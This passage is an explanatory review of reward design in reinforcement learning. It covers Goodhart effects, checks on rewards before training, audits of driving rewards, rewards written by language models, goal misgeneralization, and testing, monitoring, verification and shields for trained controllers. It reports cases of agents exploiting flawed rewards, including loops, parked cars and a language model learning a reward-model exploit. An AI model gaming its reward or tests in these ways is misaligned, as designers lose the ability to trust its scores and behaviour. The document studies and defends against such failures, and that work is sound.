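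The same theorem applies to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help. But for any finite set of policies that differ in their visit counts, there is a different reward that is unhackable and not constant.

This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if they differ only on policies that training would never find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a trusted reference policy, which is closer to what a control engineer needs to know.

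### How far to optimise a flawed reward

Training on a flawed reward may help at first and do harm later. Suppose a warehouse robot should deliver parcels, and its designer rewards it with 1 per delivery and 0.8 per shelf label scanned. A delivery takes two minutes and a scan takes one. If the robot starts idle and the learner follows the steepest increase in reward, both activities increase in the ratio 1 to 0.8 until the robot has no spare time. It then makes 21.4 deliveries and 17.1 scans per hour, for a reward of 35.1. After that, the reward can rise only if the robot gives up deliveries. Replacing one delivery with two scans raises the reward by 0.6, so the optimal policy makes no deliveries and 60 scans per hour, for a reward of 48.

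*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general mechanism by which optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The policies' discounted visit counts form a region with flat sides, and return is a linear function of those counts. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy from inside the region improves both. Once the policy reaches a side, it has to move along that side to keep improving the proxy, which may lower the true reward. In experiments on small random problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

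They also derive a stopping rule for a designer who can put an upper limit θ on the angle. The rule stops training when the proxy return gained per unit of change in the visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. If the robot's deliveries and scans are treated as the visit counts, θ is 38.7 degrees and the threshold is 0.8. The gain is 1.28 until the time runs out and 0.27 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the right moment.

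The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ. If scans were really worth 0.7 to the owner, scanning all the time would be best, with a value of 42, and stopping early would yield only 33.4. The designer also needs a trustworthy θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger.

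Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a trusted *base policy* instead, such as a model of human driving. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets. For any new policy that stays within those situations,

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

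Each gain is the increase in discounted average reward per step over the base policy. Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up half of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions. Then χ² = 1, and a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If those situations make up only 1% of the base policy's time, χ² = 99, and the bound guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain exceeds about 6 standard deviations. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the bound gives no such guarantee for a policy that does.

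Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for √χ² during training. In a version of the merging task, the true reward was −2,280 for the base policy, −57,380 after training on average speed alone, and −1,150 with the penalty. Training directly on the true reward gave −930. For each method, they report results at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

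In an insulin-dosing task, limiting only how much the actions change was not enough. Over time, slightly low doses push glucose far outside the healthy range, and training with this limit failed to improve on the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

### Whether stronger learners exploit flaws more

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They varied the size of the policy network by two to four orders of magnitude, and in some tasks also the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. More capable agents often earned a higher return on the flawed reward but a lower return on the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

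One exception to this pattern was a video game where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks also had higher game scores there. But the sudden falls make training a small network an unreliable way to test a reward, since the small network may behave well where a larger one would not.

Those 2022 experiments used control policies, but later work shows that language models also learn unintended behavior from flawed rewards. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of a small learned reward model, its score from a larger and more robust reward model fell from 16.4 to 9.2. A language model with only 1.5 billion parameters learned the exploit that Huang and colleagues reported in 2026. Neither experiment compares weaker and stronger learners on the same flaw, so they don't show whether the trend Pan and colleagues found holds for language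 models.

### Testing a reward before training

A designer can find many faults without training anything:

1. Write down pairs of trajectories whose ranking is obvious, and check that the better one has the higher return.
2. Calculate the failure rate at which taking a risk and doing nothing have equal returns.
3. Look for loops that earn more than finishing the task.
4. Solve a small model exactly, and test its optimal policy against the intention as well as the requirement.

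*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first two checks. For a self-driving car, one obvious pair to compare is a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. A published reward for the driving simulator CARLA includes 1 for every metre of progress and a penalty of at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drive that crashes halfway along a 1 km route earns 501, while the parked car earns 0.

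**The indifference calculation.** Another published reward is for crossing an intersection. The car gets −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a crash happens halfway. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
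| Waiting until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Driving and waiting are equally good when the probability of success p satisfies

$$-1=0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{9.1}{10.9}=0.835$$

The optimal policy would therefore drive rather than wait even if it crashed on 16% of its trips. The same reward was also used with a 60-second time limit for intersections where the view is blocked. Waiting then earns −3, and with the same crossing time the acceptable crash rate rises to 35%, although the car can see less.

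The designer can also choose the crash rate at which driving and waiting should be equally good, and calculate the collision penalty from it. For one crash in 100,000 trips with the 20-second limit, the penalty has to be about 1.8 × 100,000 = 180,000. Such a large penalty can hinder learning, so Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at the right level and starting training with a smaller one that rises to it as the policy improves.

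**Profitable loops.** Besides the bicycle that rode in circles, a well-known case is a racing boat that went round and round collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Suppose a boat can collect an item worth 1 at the end of every 10-step lap, with γ = 0.99. One more lap before finishing is worthwhile if the prize B for finishing satisfies

$$0.99^{9}+0.99^{10}B>B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B<9.55$$

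so a prize of 5 would leave the boat circling forever. In a small model without discounting, a standard shortest-path algorithm can detect any loop with a positive total reward. If an odd behaviour appears only after training, Knox and colleagues recommend estimating the return of that trajectory and of the same trajectory with the behaviour removed. If the worse one earns more, the reward has a loophole.

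**Solving a small model.** The warehouse robot's problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Scanning earns 0.8 per minute and delivering earns 0.5, so the optimal policy only scans. For plants with a few state variables, a designer can solve the Bellman equation on a grid, as Massiani and colleagues did for their satellite. The model has to include the actions that could cause trouble. For example, a traffic model in which every car must merge can't reveal a policy that parks a car on the ramp.

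The choice of test situations matters just as much. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, note that designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, so it may mislead in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer intended and plan cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations that would reveal a fault while the designer can still correct it. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed even though the traffic didn't look difficult, so a search for difficult-looking traffic would have missed it.

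### What an audit of driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Nine of the ten allowed them to estimate the returns:

- Seven gave the crash halfway a higher return than staying parked.
- None of the nine required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would accept a collision every 1.02 km.
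- At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane. None of the eight such papers examined closely separated these terms from the true reward.

The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But the crash often scores higher by hundreds of points, so other reasonable assumptions would rarely change the ranking.

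Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They trained a controller, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward and repeated the process. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and training time used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final controller for longer than they did while tuning. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden flaw in the reward may start to matter during this longer training.

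Booth, Knox and colleagues examined trial-and-error reward design in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle lists two faults: overfitting and invalid task specifications. An invalid specification might score each step sensibly but still give a robot more reward for carrying a parcel around than for delivering it.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. They also accept it when a controller's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the task.

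### Measuring agreement with human rankings

Checking a few obvious trajectory pairs can expose a bad reward, but a reward that passes may still be bad. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), extends the check to a person's whole ranking of trajectories. In its simplest form, it is the share of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal. Without ties, 0.27 means that about 64% of pairs match the person's order, and 0.85 about 93%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them.

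The measure is only as good as the rankings people give, and according to the 2025 paper, stated preferences may not reflect what people really believe. The measure also weights every pair equally, whereas training optimizes for the trajectory with the highest return. Suppose a reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly except that it moves the worst one to first place. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is still 0.992, but the trajectory that maximizes the reward is the worst one. A designer should therefore check the trajectories with the highest returns separately, and include deliberate attempts to exploit the reward.

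### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write a reward function from a description of the task. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3 in September 2026 and compared it with their own method, EARS. Neither approach needs to run the plant or a simulator to produce a reward.

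In EARS, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then invents outcomes by picking a total for each feature, and a person or another language model judges which of two outcomes is better. Suppose the judge prefers 10 critical cases with a strictness total of 100 to 20 cases with a total of 50. Preventing 10 cases must then matter more than avoiding 50 units of strictness, so each case must weigh more than five times as much as a unit. The next question compares two outcomes whose ranking depends on which of the remaining possible weights are used.

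The table gives the agreement with the intended reward for two of the three tasks. For each task, a language model either wrote the reward directly or answered the questions for EARS, using the same description in both cases. The realistic description is one a careful person might write, and the detailed one comes from the intended reward's code.

| Intended reward | Realistic: direct | Realistic: EARS | Detailed: direct | Detailed: EARS |
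|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Gemini 3 wrote good rewards for some aims and poor ones for others, and more detail did not reliably help. EARS mostly did better, but neither method captured the trade-off between speed and safe distances. The results are averages of only three runs, and some vary widely. For the first insulin reward, the standard error of the direct result is 0.29, larger than the result itself.

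Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train controllers on these rewards or ask people to judge the invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. They measured agreement on trajectories from controllers trained on the intended reward, so the trajectories are unlikely to include attempts to exploit a faulty one. A reward can also agree closely with the stated intention when that intention is itself mistaken. Direct prompting scored 1.00 on average speed, yet rewarding average speed led Pan and colleagues' larger policies to stop cars on the ramp.

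In the comparison, the language model could not revise its reward. Existing systems typically train a controller on the first draft, observe the behaviour and rewrite the reward, which may correct some of these errors. But this automates trial-and-error design and carries the same risk of overfitting. The four checks before training take little work by comparison, and they work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the reward.

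## Judging the trained controller

A reward can pass every test done before training and still produce a controller that fails its requirement. Most theorems about rewards cover only optimal policies, and training may stop before it reaches one. The learner may never try the right actions. A neural network may fail to reproduce good behaviour that the learner found, and a policy that is optimal in the simulator may not be optimal on the real machine.

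Theory closes only some of these gaps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), policy-gradient methods provably converge to the best policy when the policy has a softmax form, but their high variance is a weakness in practice. Methods that reuse stored experience, such as Q-learning, can become unstable when neural networks estimate the values. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning explores by rules of thumb, such as adding noise to the actions. It is still an open problem to explore in a way that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning at once.

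Comparing the learned policy with the best experience generated during training helps to tell poor exploration from poor use of experience. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy. In a deterministic simulator, a controller could match the best run by replaying its actions. So if one training run swung the pendulum up in 80 steps and held it, but the learned policy drops the rod, more exploration will probably not help. On a random plant, the best of thousands of runs is partly due to luck, so the comparison makes the use of experience look worse than it is.

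### High returns that hide failures

Suppose the best possible return is 100 and a failure lowers the return by 50. A policy that fails in 2% of runs loses one point on average, so its average return is 99. A slower policy that never fails might have an average return of 98.5 and look worse.

A policy whose return is within ε of the optimum can fail in as many as ε/50 of its runs. To be sure from the return alone that at most 0.1% of runs fail, the designer would need a policy within 0.05 points of the optimum. The 1 point lost when 2% of runs fail is also hard to detect in tests. At that failure rate, the return has a standard deviation of 7, so the average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.7.

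Controllers with excellent scores can be unsafe. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them.

Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because finding a globally optimal policy is typically not feasible in robotics. The reward in the example does not do this if safety takes priority over speed. Its optimal policy never fails, but the reward ranks the policy with 2% failures above the slower, safe one.

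*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* takes the opposite approach, requiring only that every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the control requirement. Since its learning method provably converges to such a policy, how the reward ranks worse policies doesn't affect the final result.

But the proof covers only finite plants, and a designer who stops training at a deadline may still have an imperfect policy. Skalse and Abate's argument is therefore the stronger one for neural network controllers. Even a correct ranking shows only that one policy is better than another, and both may fail the requirement. The designer has to test the requirement separately unless the reward comes with a threshold such as De Lellis and colleagues' σ.

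### Learning the wrong goal

A policy can also do well throughout training and then pursue something else in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

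The reward was correct, but going right earned as much as seeking the coin in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Success rates can hide this fault too. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent didn't seek out the coin, yet it collected it in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, close to a baseline agent's 55.50%.

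*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why nearly optimal training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level then has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum, so training that ends within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it.

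One remedy for a policy that ignores the intended goal is to keep choosing training levels where it has high *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's own return. Such a policy has high regret in exactly the levels that reveal the problem, so it trains on more of them. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return is provably within ε of the optimum on any mix of the available levels.

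In three maze games, standard training on random levels learned the wrong goal unless the revealing levels made up about 10% of levels in two games, or 1% in the third. The regret-based methods mostly learned the right goal even when these levels were rarer. But in the most complex game, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

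Retraining may not completely remove a wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. When they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. The mazes are toy environments, but the results suggest that an engineer who corrects a reward and continues training should test situations in which the old and new rewards favour different behaviour.

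### Testing the requirement itself

An engineer can check a finished controller in several ways, which prove different things:

| Check | What a pass proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count failures in random runs | The failure rate is below a bound, at a stated confidence | Independent runs under the conditions of use |
| Search for bad starting states | Only that the starts tried are safe | An accurate simulator |
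| Monitor a run | That run met the formula | Correct sensor readings |
| Verify the network | No failure from any state in a region | Access to the network, and limits on how the plant can behave |
| Add a shield | Unsafe actions are blocked | A correct model of everything that affects safety |

Whatever the reward design, the trained controller needs a pass-or-fail test of the requirement, not the reward. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task or if its safety cost exceeds a budget. Both tests are needed because a controller that stops immediately may be perfectly safe, and one that ignores the safety limit may complete every task.

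One study tested 12 learned controllers for 10,000 episodes each. A simulated car trained with PPO never failed its task but broke the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. Training with a Lagrange multiplier lowered the total failure rate in every comparison, but often not by enough. For a four-legged robot trained with PPO, adding the multiplier reduced the share of episodes that broke the safety budget of 100 from 97.5% to 79.7%. The limit on average cost during training was 25, but because 79.7% of test episodes exceeded 100, the average cost in testing must have been at least 79.

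Only two of the 12 controllers passed the test, which required the upper bound on the failure rate to be at most 5%. Another controller failed in 4.6% of its runs but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.1%.

GS and colleagues also added noise to imitate the difference between a simulator and a real machine. Sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range raised the PPO car's total failure rate from 19.5% to 74.5%. Action noise of 10% left the rate at about 20%. They trained each controller only once, so the results apply to these controllers and not to the algorithms in general.

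### How many runs are enough

If a controller fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026) bounds the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and at 5.8% after 50. After 300, the bound is 0.99%. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of runs fail takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, bounding the rate at 1% takes 473 runs in total instead of 299.

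The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every failure. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 in a row. If an engineer tests ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes all 300 runs is about 40%. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen controller on a fresh set of runs, or use a stricter confidence level for each test. GS and colleagues use stricter levels, so that the bounds for all their noise settings hold simultaneously.

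The calculation also assumes independent runs. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about objects the robot has never handled, the sample size is the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. Three hundred grasps of the same ten objects count as ten samples for such a claim.

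Hundreds of runs on real hardware can be expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reduces the cost by combining a few real runs with many simulated ones to get a confidence interval for performance on the hardware.

### Searching for bad starting states

Random runs easily miss rare failures. If the pendulum controller fails from 1 starting state in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random starts will all succeed.

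With only two state variables, an engineer can instead try every combination of 100 angles and 100 speeds, which takes 10,000 runs, or ten million simulator steps. The engineer can then search more finely around the starts from which the controller came closest to missing its deadline. One failure shows that the controller doesn't meet a requirement covering all these starts. These runs can't go into the estimate of the failure rate, because the engineer didn't choose the starts at random.

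A search for the states where the controller gets the lowest return may find only states from which no controller could succeed. Searching for the highest regret avoids this. Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return, so it is zero where failure is inevitable and every policy gets the same return.

### Monitoring runs against a formula

A program can check each run against a requirement written in temporal logic. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) turns a formula into a monitor that gives a score between 0 and 1 at every step. The monitor keeps the lowest score so far for "always" and the highest for "eventually". If a drone's scaled clearance from the wall is 0.8, then 0.3, then 0.6, the score for "always clear of the wall" ends at 0.3, which shows how close the drone came, as a pass-or-fail monitor would not.

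There is a proof that the monitor's score always equals the value of the formula and that the monitor's size grows only in proportion to the formula's length. The monitor was built to supply rewards during training, but the proof doesn't depend on that use, so an engineer could also run it on a finished controller. This works well only if the requirements have deadlines. If the pendulum must "eventually" be upright, no finite run can show that it never will be.

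### Verifying a small network

Verification covers every state in a region at once. Take the earlier plant x′ = 1.1x + u and a small network that computes

$$u=-0.5\max(0,x)+0.5\max(0,-x)$$

The aim is to prove that a state between −1 and 1 always stays there. When x can take any value in this range, each maximum lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and x′ between −1.6 and 1.6. The bound on x′ is too wide to prove the claim because the calculation does not account for u being negative whenever x is positive.

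Splitting the range tightens the bounds. For x between 0.5 and 1, u is between −0.5 and −0.25, so x′ is between 0.05 and 0.85. For x between 0 and 0.5, x′ is between −0.25 and 0.55. The negative half is symmetric, so the bounds on the four pieces prove that the state never leaves the range, even with a disturbance of up to 0.15 per step.

Splitting each of Lunar Lander's eight state variables into four would divide the state space into 65,536 pieces, and larger networks usually need finer pieces. GS and colleagues note that such methods typically require access to the network or building a mathematical certificate, which is often infeasible when a supplier provides only the controller's outputs.

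### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A *shield* checks the controller's actions while it runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. One gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

To compute a shield, the designer needs a model of the plant that includes everything relevant to safety. The algorithm starts by marking the unsafe states as dangerous. It then repeatedly marks every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a dangerous state, whatever the controller does. When no more states qualify, the unmarked states are a viability kernel for the worst possible behavior of the surroundings. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system out of the dangerous states.

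In a simulated delivery task, a second drone could move in any way, including to cause a collision. The shielded learner never violated the safety requirement, even during training, and learned in much less time than an unshielded one.

When some risk is unavoidable, the shield can allow an action if the lowest achievable probability of failure within a set number of steps afterwards is at most ε. In a windy version of the delivery task, shields with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05 led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or a shield that allowed no risk.

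But this limit applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and a safe one never fails. With ε = 0.1, the shield allows the risky action at every step, because the controller could take only safe actions afterwards. A controller that takes the risky action at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

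Every guarantee also depends on the model. A shield can't avoid a building that the model omits or the camera fails to recognise. A shield may also block actions the controller needs to finish its task, so the engineer should count failures with the controller and shield running together.
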